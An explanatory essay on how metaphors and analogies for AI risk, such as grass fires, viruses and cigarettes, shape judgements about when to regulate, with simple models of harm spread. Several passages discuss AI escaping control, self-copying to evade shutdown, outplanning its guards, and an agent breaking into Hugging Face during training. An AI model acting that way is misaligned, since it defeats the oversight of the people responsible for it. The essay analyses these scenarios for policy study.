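# Metaphors and analogies for AI risk, and how they affect the urgency of regulation

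## What metaphors and analogies are, and what makes regulation urgent

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear weapons, electricity, a new drug or social media. They also describe companies as being in a race and laws as guardrails. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review of AI metaphors and their bearing on policy. These comparisons usually suggest when the danger will arrive and so, often implicitly, how soon governments have to write rules.

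One AI risk is programs that find weak points in other people's software and break in. Somebody could compare this risk to a campfire, which burns inside a ring of stones while people sit around it and step on the occasional spark that lands outside. This comparison suggests passing a law after the first few sparks, when officials have seen where they land. Waiting would do little harm, because a bucket of water will work as well next year as it does today.

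Somebody else could describe the same risk as a grass fire in a dry, windy field, where the burning edge grows longer every minute. One person with a wet blanket can put it out in the first minute, but by the thirtieth a fire brigade may not be able to. This description implies that the law has to exist before the fire starts.

The software is the same in both cases, and neither speaker has offered any facts about how often break-ins happen or how quickly companies repair them. Yet their dates could be years apart.

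### Metaphor, analogy and frame

A metaphor speaks of one thing as if it were another, as in "AI is a wildfire". In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and Johnson argued that metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another", and not just decoration. Their main example is that English speakers treat arguments as war. People attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and they also plan strategies and see the other person as an opponent. Lakoff and Johnson suggest that in a culture that treated arguing as a dance, people would argue so differently that outsiders might not recognise it as arguing.

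One metaphor also drags others in behind it. If time is money, then time is a limited resource, and a person can waste it or run out of it. By the same route, anyone who accepts that AI is a grass fire has more or less accepted that there is dry fuel lying about and that a late bucket is useless. (Lakoff and Johnson's evidence is mostly about how people talk. Whether voters would want different laws if they talked differently is a matter for experiments.)

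An analogy is a comparison that matches the parts and relations of a familiar case, the source, to those of a less familiar one, the target. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) set out rules for what people carry over from source to target. In her account, someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The hearer then drops attributes, which are facts about one object alone, such as the sun's being yellow, but keeps the relations between objects. Since the planets revolve around the sun, the hearer infers that the electrons revolve around the nucleus.

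People leave out even some relations when they draw an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which changing one quantity changes the others, and heat is not part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

Under Gentner's mapping rules, the grass fire's flames correspond to break-ins, the dry grass to unrepaired software, and the fire brigade to the regulator. Colour and heat drop out, leaving a chain of causes in which dry fuel lets the fire spread, spreading lengthens its edge, and a longer edge needs more firefighters than anyone has. The timing is part of that chain, so if Gentner is right, it is one of the last things a hearer would drop. But the rules don't test whether the chain also holds for break-ins.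 Gentner meant them to describe how people interpret a situation, and people can interpret one wrongly.

Gentner thought that many metaphors, perhaps most, are analogies, because they mainly convey relations. The exceptions convey a striking attribute, as when someone calls a tall woman a giraffe. Maas acknowledges that the two terms have different strict definitions but uses them almost interchangeably for policy work, because people process information by metaphor and by analogy in similar ways. That seems right, since a minister may hear "wildfire" in a speech and reason from it as they would from a worked-out comparison. A worked-out comparison is easier for critics to check, though, because its parts are explicit.

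Maas also writes that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But a metaphor can be wrong about timing, because it can lead a government to expect ten years to prepare when it has two.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features prominent and leaves others out, and it need not contain a metaphor. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman writes that American news coverage before the Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. The coverage left out negotiation, so the public could debate little besides when to go to war.

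A framing effect is a measurable shift in people's judgements caused by a change of wording alone. In a famous case that Entman retells, 72 percent of people chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 lives for certain, but only 22 percent chose the identical programme when told that 400 people would die.

### Urgency, strictness and severity

Regulatory urgency is how soon a person or government thinks work on binding rules must start. It differs from strictness, which is how much the rules require, and from severity, which is how bad the harm would be. For example, someone who expects a catastrophe in forty years, with plenty of signs beforehand, may see no need for a law this decade. Someone else may want a modest rule against cloned voices in place by spring because there is an election in May.

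Mixing these up makes disagreements look deeper than they are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that even people who strongly agree on regulating AI sometimes disagree about when and how. The paper describes a camp that wants to avoid highly committal policy until there is compelling evidence, and it objects to that camp's reasoning when the rules would bring transparency and accountability. This is a good objection, because such rules are one of the ways a government gets evidence. But a person could accept it and still share the camp's worry about heavy rules. For example, a government could introduce light reporting requirements now and leave a licensing system for later.

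The latest safe date to start work on a rule is *H* − *L*, where *H* is the date at which a harm becomes impossible to recover from and *L* is the time it takes to write the rule, pass it and get it enforced.

Suppose the unrecoverable harm is 5 years away (*H*) and legislating takes 3 years (*L*). The government then has 2 years before it must begin. If the harm is only 2 years away, the government is already a year late in starting. It would then have to shorten *L*, perhaps by using powers it already holds, or increase *H* by slowing the technology.

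Averaging uncertain estimates can make regulation look less urgent than it is. Suppose half the experts say 2 years and the other half say 8. A minister who uses the average of 5 finds 2 years to spare. But if each half is equally likely to be right, there is an even chance that the minister is already starting too late.

*H* is the date of unrecoverable harm, which can fall long after the first harm. *H* − *L* is only the latest safe date to start. It doesn't follow that waiting until then is wise, or that the rule is worth having.

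### Five assumptions about timing

The legislature and the enforcing agency largely determine *L*. Comparisons bear mostly on the rest, and a comparison can supply up to five assumptions:

1. Date of harm: when does serious damage begin?
2. Speed of spread: once it begins, how long before nobody can contain it?
3. Prior warning: does something alarming but survivable happen first?
4. Reversibility: can people undo the damage afterwards, and at what price?
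5. Cost of acting early: what does a society lose if it regulates and the danger turns out to be smaller, later or different?

A harm's start date, speed and reversibility determine *H*. A harm that starts in year 3 and takes 2 years to get out of hand has an *H* of 5, and a harm that people can always undo has no *H*. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to legislate, *L*, before the harm becomes unrecoverable. If that happens in year 5 and legislating takes 3 years, a warning in year 1 is useful, but a warning in year 4 comes two years too late, however forceful it is. The drawbacks of acting early determine how long before the latest workable date it makes sense to start.

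Arguments for regulating quickly depend heavily on how fast harm spreads. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), when AI systems are closely connected with other parts of society and harms can feed on themselves, the harm from delay often multiplies while the burden of early safeguards often only adds up. To use invented numbers, damage that doubles every six months is sixteen times as large after two years, while a safeguard that adds one unit of burden every six months has added four. This difference is close to decisive if the harm spreads like a grass fire, but it is no argument for hurrying if the harm stays where it started. The paper draws its precautionary conclusion only for certain cases.

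Irreversibility can make regulation more or less urgent. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) asked when a government should cut a pollutant that builds up over time. The damage may be permanent, which favours acting now. But a power company that installs a filter never gets the money back, which favours waiting for better information.

In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the cost of the policy cannot be recovered. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would adopt the policy once the harm per unit was high enough for the damage avoided to justify the cost. Pindyck finds that the government should instead wait until the harm per unit reaches that threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. The new threshold is one and a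 half times the ordinary one if γ is 3, and twice the ordinary one if greater uncertainty lowers γ to 2.

This result counts against the view that uncertainty about AI is by itself a reason to hurry, but it depends on its assumptions. A reporting rule that a parliament can repeal next year sinks much less money than a filter, and a government that waits gets no warning of a catastrophe that arrives in one step. An earlier model by Charles Kolstad, which Pindyck summarises, shows how much the sunk cost matters. If pollution is permanent and there is no sunk cost, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should pollute now.

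*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how a society should adopt a technology such as AI while it learns about the risks. The best path in the model is gradual adoption. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, which is the reverse of what most people would guess. The model covers adoption rather than legislation, but it is relevant to the drawbacks of acting early, because it implies that some delay in adoption is worthwhile. The value of delay depends heavily on how people learn about the risks. Delay always means forgoing some benefits in the meantime, but if people learn mainly by watching the technology in use rather than by studying it in a laboratory, delay also postpones the knowledge they were waiting for.

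### Collingridge's dilemma

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate *H*. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can estimate it well enough early in a technology's life. Society can still control the technology then, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

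Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because many of them appear only after people have built it into their work and habits. Control gets harder for much the same reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with a stake in keeping a technology form around it as it spreads, and then resist regulation.

In the arithmetic above, this means that *L* grows while a government waits. In the case with 5 years until unrecoverable harm and 3 years to legislate, the government had 2 years to spare. If each year of waiting adds six months to the job, it has only 1 year and 4 months, and it will probably learn this afterwards.

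Lawyers have a related term, the "pacing problem", for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding Collingridge's dilemma in AI policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. The risk of entrenchment adds to Collingridge's dilemma, because a bad early rule may be as hard to remove as a bad technology.

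Comparisons matter so much to decisions about when to regulate AI because nobody has a record of what AI does over thirty years, so people rely on the record of something else. Which record they choose may depend partly on what they happen to remember. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* (2025) reports that earlier research found people tend to recall past cases by surface likeness rather than shared structure, although other researchers later disputed this.

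Borrowing from experience with other technologies sometimes works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, and that most of the major successes involved familiar mechanisms of harm. A new engine may be unprecedented, but scientists already understand how the chemicals in its exhaust behave. Even in these cases, regulation tended to come late and then catch up, which the article says counts as success only if natural systems can withstand the harm without collapsing suddenly or permanently. The article places AI among the technologies it considers hardest to manage, where one name covers many activities with different risks. Experience with another technology may therefore apply to one of those activities but not the others.

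*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and making decisions that people can correct when they turn out badly. For instance, a society can change course more easily if it relies on many small units of production rather than a few very large ones. These remedies keep *L* from growing and reduce the losses from acting too soon, without requiring a better forecast of *H*.

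## When an argument from analogy succeeds or fails

An argument that uses another technology's record to draw a conclusion about AI has a standard form. The other technology (the source) has some property. AI (the target) resembles the source in the respects that produce that property. Therefore AI has the property too.

The requirement that the similarity be "in the respects that produce that property" matters most, and people often leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the looser textbook version, in which the target only has to be similar in certain known respects. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows how little this version proves. Being the same colour among swans is logically like being the same length among lines, because in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the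 same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

According to the encyclopedia, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy, but philosophers have proposed conditions. In the 1960s, Mary Hesse proposed that the similarities must be causally related, in the source, to the property being inferred in the target, and that the target must not have been shown to lack the essential part of that cause.

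Hesse's requirement of a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted one is too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He had no causal account linking the twelve similarities to the thirteenth, but he wasn't asking anyone to rely on his guess. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A government deciding whether to legislate before a catastrophe can't test its analogy that way, so Hesse's standard suits it better.

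### Are cigarettes a reason to regulate AI?

Suppose somebody argues that cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments are right to regulate them. AI may also do more harm than good, they say, so governments should regulate it too.

A critic could deny that governments should regulate cigarettes, perhaps because smokers know the risks. The speaker can avoid this objection fairly easily by switching to asbestos. The claim that AI is like cigarettes in the ways that matter is much harder to defend.

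The critic might object that tobacco companies lied to the public for decades, and the speaker can reply that governments could justly regulate even an honestly sold cigarette. If the critic then objects that nicotine is addictive, the speaker can answer that addiction matters because addicts don't freely accept the risk, and that patients whose hospital closes because an AI system broke into its computers don't freely accept it either.

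By this point the argument is that governments may regulate risks people haven't agreed to run, and that AI imposes such risks. It no longer depends on the comparison with cigarettes. That comparison helped the speaker find the principle about regulation, but the argument still fails if the principle is false.

Comparing AI to smoking doesn't establish how soon governments should regulate AI. Smoking mostly kills people after decades, so a government that regulates late can still protect the next generation. An argument from smoking to regulating AI this year needs another premise about how AI causes harm. If AI's harms built up as slowly as smoking's, that would be a reason for less hurry.

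### Explaining, suggesting and proving

People use analogies to explain an idea, suggest a hypothesis or prove a conclusion. An analogy that explains an idea very well can still be useless for proving a conclusion.

An argument from analogy can be a proof. For example, engineers can predict some of the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form describe both. Nobody has such equations for AI and nuclear weapons, or for AI and electricity.

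An analogy needs much less support to suggest a hypothesis than to establish one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from 1934, when a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms and one of them made mice curl their tails into an S. He knew of only one other drug that did this, morphine, so he guessed that the new one might also relieve pain. Tests on animals and eventually people showed that it did. The shared effect on mice was a good reason to test the drug for pain relief, but far too little evidence to conclude without testing that it worked.

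An analogy needs even less to succeed as an explanation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training AI to evolution. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food, which supplied energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. The comparison illustrates how a training process might produce desires that later diverge from its goal.

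But *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that where food is plentiful, people who eat sucralose instead of sugar may be healthier, which is closer to what evolution was selecting for. The reviewer complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". Transformer's *Book Review* says the book's parables often convey a point effectively, but finds no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around if superior beings wipe out inferior ones. Both reviewers understood the ideas but doubted that the comparisons established them.

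People use analogies most when they are least able to check them. In a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people therefore typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better.

### Analogies mistaken for models

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Matthew Barnett, 2024) collects ten comparisons from people who talk about AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building advanced AI was sort of like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likened AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. Barnett objects that such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, yet leave listeners feeling that they have heard a specific, credible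 model when often none exists.

Barnett also thinks people choose their comparisons selectively. In a podcast interview, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned people who raise lion cubs or baby chimpanzees, which may be charming but could tear your face off when they grow up. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows a carefully raised AI *could* turn on people, but not that this is likely.

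Someone could defend comparing AI to a chimpanzee by saying that humans have domesticated very few species. Someone else could defend comparing it to a dog by saying that breeders selected dogs for good temper, much as developers adjust AI systems towards behaviour they like. But then they are arguing about whether training reliably produces good character, which they could do without comparing AI to animals.

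Barnett does allow analogies as evidence if people collect all the relevant cases, instead of their favourites, and work out how often the outcome occurred. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to do this for AI catastrophe in *AI Reference Classes*. For one class, which relies on a likeness between advanced AI and intelligent species, the estimates ran from less than one in a billion to 50 percent. Their weighted average was 5.99 percent by one method and 0.0141 percent by another, a more than four-hundredfold difference, so a minister couldn't use them to set a deadline for regulation.

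The policy researcher David Manheim replied to Barnett that nobody can observe AI systems that don't exist yet, so the alternative to analogy is often just intuition. Barnett had called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, and Manheim noted that "straightforward" is a metaphor too, one that makes a straight line sound more sensible than a curve. Barnett expected AI systems to be "born directly into our society", to improve gradually, and to face more regulation as their effects grew. He presented this as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument, but anyone who absorbed it would feel much less urgency about regulation than someone who had just heard the virus analogy.

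Others who replied took the middle position that analogies are weak evidence, which a detailed model or a fair count of past cases should override. This seems right. Chris Leong added that most people need something concrete, and suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible competing one and explaining where AI falls between them.

Sceptics of AI risk use analogies too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables. In one, people try to enslave young dragons, which will roast their captors once grown, and it makes little difference whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and his co-authors object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They then argue that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which people can notice and fix problems, just as genetically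 enhanced superhumans would, although those don't exist either.

The comparison with Microsoft is better. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world, so something can clearly be between harmless and unstoppable. But the example doesn't show whether AI would stay in that range for ten years, which would leave time for several rounds of legislation, or for ten weeks, which would leave time for none.

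### Which differences matter

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) distrusts articles that argue from AI being just like something else, whether they conclude that it is nothing new or that it will certainly cause some outcome. He thinks modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of object and that no single metaphor captures all its essential features.

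One of his examples is the "stochastic parrot", a name that critics gave to language models because they are trained to reproduce patterns in text. Barak agrees that this is literally true of the training, but he compares two versions of OpenAI's early model GPT-3. The larger version was only slightly better at predicting text, with roughly a 17.7 percent chance of guessing the next piece, against 14 percent for the smaller. On three-digit subtraction, it scored 94.2 percent, against 9.2. Someone who judged the models by how well they predicted text would have expected only a small improvement. A regulator who judged models this way could be surprised by a large improvement instead of having time to prepare for it.

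Barak also points out a weakness in his own earlier argument that deep learning resembles human learning more than it resembles statistics. If it does, AI systems should benefit greatly from studying easy material before hard material, as pupils do, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of this. He recommends saying that one *aspect* of AI is like something else.

Manheim, who had defended analogies against Barnett, attacked a particular one in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which scientists have studied for a long time. AI could do harm through computers, courts, elections, power grids and markets, few of which anybody built to withstand it. Laboratories also had established rules for handling pathogens and reporting disease, while at the time nobody had settled what AI companies should report or to whom. (Some governments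 have since written such rules. In any case, a lack of rules for AI is a poor reason to ignore a field that has them.)

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to counting similarities and differences. He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike or more different. They are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy, but probably not in one about films. A difference counts against an analogy only if it undermines the point the analogy is meant to support.

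Byrnes has the better argument in this exchange, and Manheim's own concessions support it. Manheim accepts people saying that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early against exponential growth. He objects to the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. The differences he lists weaken that claim about how to regulate AI, but they have little bearing on when to regulate it. The COVID-19 comparison still needs a further argument, because the number of sick people doubles in an epidemic, whereas in AI it may be computing power or skill that doubles, and harm may not double along with it.

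### "AI is different"

One can also dismiss every precedent by saying that AI is different. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) gives the example of someone who argues that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. The usual answer is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, and that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would have neither.

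AgentMa objects that no observation of present systems can count against this kind of answer, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and whoever describes it can supply any difference the argument needs. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

The complaint is fair about some people, but not about the answer on slaves. Slaveholders kept control partly because they were better armed and organised than the people they held, and an AI that could outplan its guards would remove that advantage. This is an ordinary objection about how control works. Such an objection becomes an evasion when the speaker can't say which difference matters, or what evidence would show that the difference was absent.

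It is consistent to accept a precedent for one question and reject it for another. For example, a commenter called Vivek S thinks the history of earlier technologies is a decent guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. He doesn't think it shows whether AI will automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing that than electricity or television had.

An AI agent called Luci, commenting on *But AI is Different*, pointed out that AgentMa's doubts about confidently predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone also apply to confidently classing it with past technologies. Luci concluded that wide uncertainty calls for caution when the possible losses are lopsided. That condition is essential because uncertainty alone can favour waiting, as it did in Pindyck's model of pollution policy.

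People who oppose new rules can also say that AI is different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics often reject proposals modelled on nuclear governance, arguing that the two fields are too different. They too need to explain which difference matters.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) blame the failure of AI policy on what they call the "analogy trap". They argue that governments have treated AI as an instrument by classing it with products, online platforms or infrastructure, and have ended up with a patchwork of conflicting rules.

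Their objection to the product analogy is the most relevant to the timing of regulation. Product-safety law concentrates on when goods reach the market, which makes sense for a toaster because it is harmless in a warehouse. AI developers make many of the important choices long before a sale, and the effects may be hard to undo by the time regulators examine the system. If an AI system can also do damage inside the company building it, regulators no longer have that reason to wait for a sale.

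It is less clear that analogies caused the patchwork. Regulators may arrive late because their legal powers begin at the point of sale, or because companies lobbied for that, and a largely conceptual paper can't show which explanation is right. The law can also put one thing in several categories without confusion. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors note that American law treats Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for trading, but a van is likewise an asset to the tax office and a vehicle to the traffic police, and this causes no trouble.

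One proposal is to treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, states and enterprises. The argument is that law came to treat corporations as actors without supposing that they have souls. This is also an analogy and needs the same scrutiny as any other. Law restrains a corporation largely because the people who own and run it dislike fines and prison. The comparison doesn't show whether anything in an AI system would respond to a penalty in that way.

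### A test for comparisons

Four steps will catch most of these mistakes:

1. Name the conclusion, including any date it implies.
2. Name the mechanism that produces it in the source.
3. Check for that mechanism in the target.
4. Try a rival comparison that fits about as well, and see whether the conclusion survives.

Someone might use Carlsmith's analogy of an engineered virus to argue that governments need rules before the first AI system escapes, because containment will only get harder. A virus gets harder to contain because each infected person infects several others. The argument therefore depends on whether an escaped AI system could start copies of itself on new computers faster than people could shut them down. People can investigate this without the analogy, by finding out how much computing power each copy needs, who controls that computing power and how quickly they would notice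 the copies.

A leaked document is a reasonable alternative to the virus analogy. Nobody can recall a leaked document, but it doesn't spread by itself, and the damage depends on what its readers do. Both analogies support strict security rules before anything escapes, but only the virus analogy implies that governments also need emergency powers ready for the first few hours after an escape.

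## Campfires and grass fires: contained and spreading danger

The same flame can be a campfire or start a grass fire, depending on the ground around it. Several people who worry about AI have written stories in which someone lights a fire and learns too late which kind it is.

In one story, a band of children in a dry field learn to make fire. A girl warns that the field could burn. The others say that they have never seen a field catch fire, that this fire is too small to do anything, and that they will be more careful if it gets bigger. They light larger and larger fires. Now and then an ember drifts into the grass and goes out, and the others take this as proof that she was wrong. Word spreads, and soon there are fires across the grassland every night.

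Then a storm knocks over a bonfire and the field catches fire. A few of the children stamp it out with bare feet, get burned, and go to warn the rest. Some bands give up fire. Others reply that it can't have been so bad if feet could put it out, or that there is no point in stopping while everyone else carries on. They accept some mild rules, and their countermeasures deal with two more wildfires. The last fire begins when one neighbour, in a quarrel over rubbish, pushes a burning stick into the other's heap of vegetable trimmings. The stick seems to go out, but an hour later the heap catches fire, then the house, then all the grassland, and nobody survives.

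Another story is about a tribe in a dry forest. A caveman version of Yudkowsky warns that fire could destroy the forest, while sceptics say that it can light only tinder and that the tribe should worry about people touching it. A caveman version of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announces that the fire can burn logs and promises special gloves. Heat stands for intelligence, fuel for opportunities, and sparks for AI systems that escape. Because fire kills people without hating them, the analogy is meant to stop listeners from imagining an evil scientist.

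*Open Fire*, by logranmar (2026), tells a similar story without mentioning AI, although one caveman practises "vibe hunting", apparently a joke about people who let AI write their software. The elders argue over whether everyone should have fire or only a few trusted caves, and two of them fight. Meanwhile an ember escapes from an enclosure at the edge of the village, or perhaps in the rival settlement.

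### The argument inside the stories

Without the cave people, the argument has four premises:

1. Small fires that stayed put don't show that large ones will.
2. Many people can light fires, and nobody controls all of them.
3. A single escape is enough to burn the field.
4. Once the field is burning, it is too late to write rules or train a fire brigade.

If all four are true, the safe time to make rules is before any field has burned, when supporters of regulation have the least evidence for it.

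The more people keep fires, the more likely it is that one will escape. Suppose 100 bands each keep a fire, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting it escape. Every band can truthfully call itself careful, but the chance of at least one escape that year is 63 percent. If every band cut its own chance to a tenth, the overall chance would still be almost 10 percent. A rule that binds only the most responsible bands would do little to reduce the risk from the others.

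Whether a single escape is enough depends on the field. One ember can burn a whole field of unbroken grass, but not a field divided by streams and bare paths. For AI, the equivalent question is how many computers, companies and public services share the same weaknesses, and whether damage to one helps to damage the next.

The children's story fits the argument less well than it seems. The children get a serious warning when the first field catches, and two more afterwards, with months to respond. Their countermeasures work until somebody sticks a burning branch in a rubbish heap. So the story is partly about rules that were too weak rather than too late. It also includes a downside of regulation, since the owner of the rubbish heap used to stoke fires for a living and lost his work because the new rules mean fewer fires.

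### Why dead embers prove so little

A simple model of fire shows how much reassurance to take from embers that went out. It does not model AI, for which nobody has measured the corresponding numbers.

Suppose each ember that lands in the grass lights some number of new embers before it dies. If the average is 0.9, one ember leads to 0.9 more, which lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

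If each burning patch of grass ignites an average of 0.99 others, a fire that starts in one patch will burn about 100 in total. If the average is above 1, the fire can keep spreading until the grass runs out. A fairly small change in how dry the grass is can therefore turn a small fire into a disaster.

But an ember in dangerous grass usually goes out too. Suppose the average is 1.1, and the number of new embers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent chance events. Then a third of embers light nothing at all. Others light one or two that light nothing. Call the chance that an ember's whole line eventually dies out *q*. If the ember lights *k* others, all *k* of their lines must die out as well, which has probability *q* multiplied by itself *k* times. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

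*q* = e^(1.1(*q* − 1)),

and the solution below 1 is about 0.82. So even in a field where fire can spread without limit, a single ember dies out about 82 percent of the time.

Suppose the girl and her critics agree that the field is equally likely to be the safe kind (0.9) or the spreading kind (1.1). Five embers land and all die out. This was certain in the safe field and had about a 38 percent chance in the spreading one. The probability that the field is the spreading kind falls from 50 percent to 0.38/1.38, or about 28 percent.

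The critics are right that the dead embers are evidence, but they are treating a 28 percent chance as zero. They could collect more evidence by waiting for ten embers. But if the field is the kind where fire spreads, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one of the ten takes hold, so waiting to find out would probably burn the field.

The strength of the evidence from the five embers depends on how dangerous the spreading field would be. The table compares the safe field with three different spreading fields, and each comparison starts from even odds.

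| Average number of embers each ember lights in the spreading field | Chance that one ember dies out there | Chance that the field is the spreading kind after five embers die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 42% | about 1% |
| 2 | 20% | about 0.03% |

Five dead embers all but rule out a highly flammable field. They are much weaker evidence against a field just past the threshold, but fire there also spreads more slowly. If each round of embers starts 1.1 times as many fires as the last, an established fire takes about seven rounds to double, whereas at 2 it doubles every round. Seven rounds would be little help if each took a minute, but if each took a month, a government with emergency powers might have time to act.

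Firebreaks also do more good near the threshold. If each ember starts an average of 1.1 others, a firebreak that catches one in five lowers the average to 0.88, and one ember then leads to about eight in all. If the average is 2, the firebreak has to catch more than half to bring it below 1. An early rule can therefore miss many cases and still prevent a disaster, provided that the danger is only slightly past the threshold.

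Two of the model's assumptions favor the critics. The first is that the embers are independent, but if all five landed in the same damp corner, they count for little more than one. The second is that the field stays the same, but five embers that died in April are little evidence of what would happen in August. The second assumption matters more for AI, because developers keep making systems more capable, so a safe record with last year's systems is little evidence that newer ones are safe.

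In 2026, during training at OpenAI, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that makes tools for building AI applications. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, describes the alarmed headlines that followed. In the terms of the model, an ember landed outside the ring of stones. To judge whether the field would burn, one would have to know whether the agent could have used this break-in to gain the passwords or computing power for more than one further break-in, or would have stopped when somebody switched it off. A count of incidents doesn't include this information.

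### Fire as a reason to go ahead

People also use fire to argue against alarm. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) says that nobody foresaw the final effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. Fire is dangerous, as the phrase "playing with fire" reflects, but he thinks it was good, on net, that people went ahead with it. He concludes that any specific long-run prediction about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true, and that society should "take the plunge".

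The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine" without an argument. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't make it safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1 percent chance wouldn't help, because the probabilities would depend on how finely one divided the possibilities.

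Alexander also considers the historical record. None of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his account, a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. He adds that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50 percent chance, and that anyone who gives a different number needs a specific case for it. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent.

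Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but he doesn't challenge the example of fire, which has its own weaknesses. Anybody standing in dry grass could have foreseen that a campfire might set it alight, even though nobody could have foreseen steel or steam engines. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* contains a similar objection, that engineers can foresee that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down even if they know little about the long-term effects of nuclear power.

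Fire was also a good bet partly because the possible losses were limited. Early fire-makers risked only a valley or a forest, because rivers, wet ground and seas kept any fire from reaching everyone. If a fire destroyed one band, others were left to learn from it. Applying Cowen's example to AI assumes that the worst AI accidents would also be limited in reach.

Cowen is mostly discussing whether to go ahead with AI at all. A person could go ahead with fire and still put stones around it on the first night. Cowen also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and has funded some of it. The example of fire is therefore a much stronger argument against banning AI than against regulating it early.

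Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, is known for calling AI more profound than fire or electricity. Prakash (2023) recalls in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* that when Pichai made the comparison in 2018, he added that fire "kills people, too", and that people had to overcome its dangers as well as harness it. In 2023 he said that "over time, there has to be regulation", and mentioned penalties for harmful deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI.

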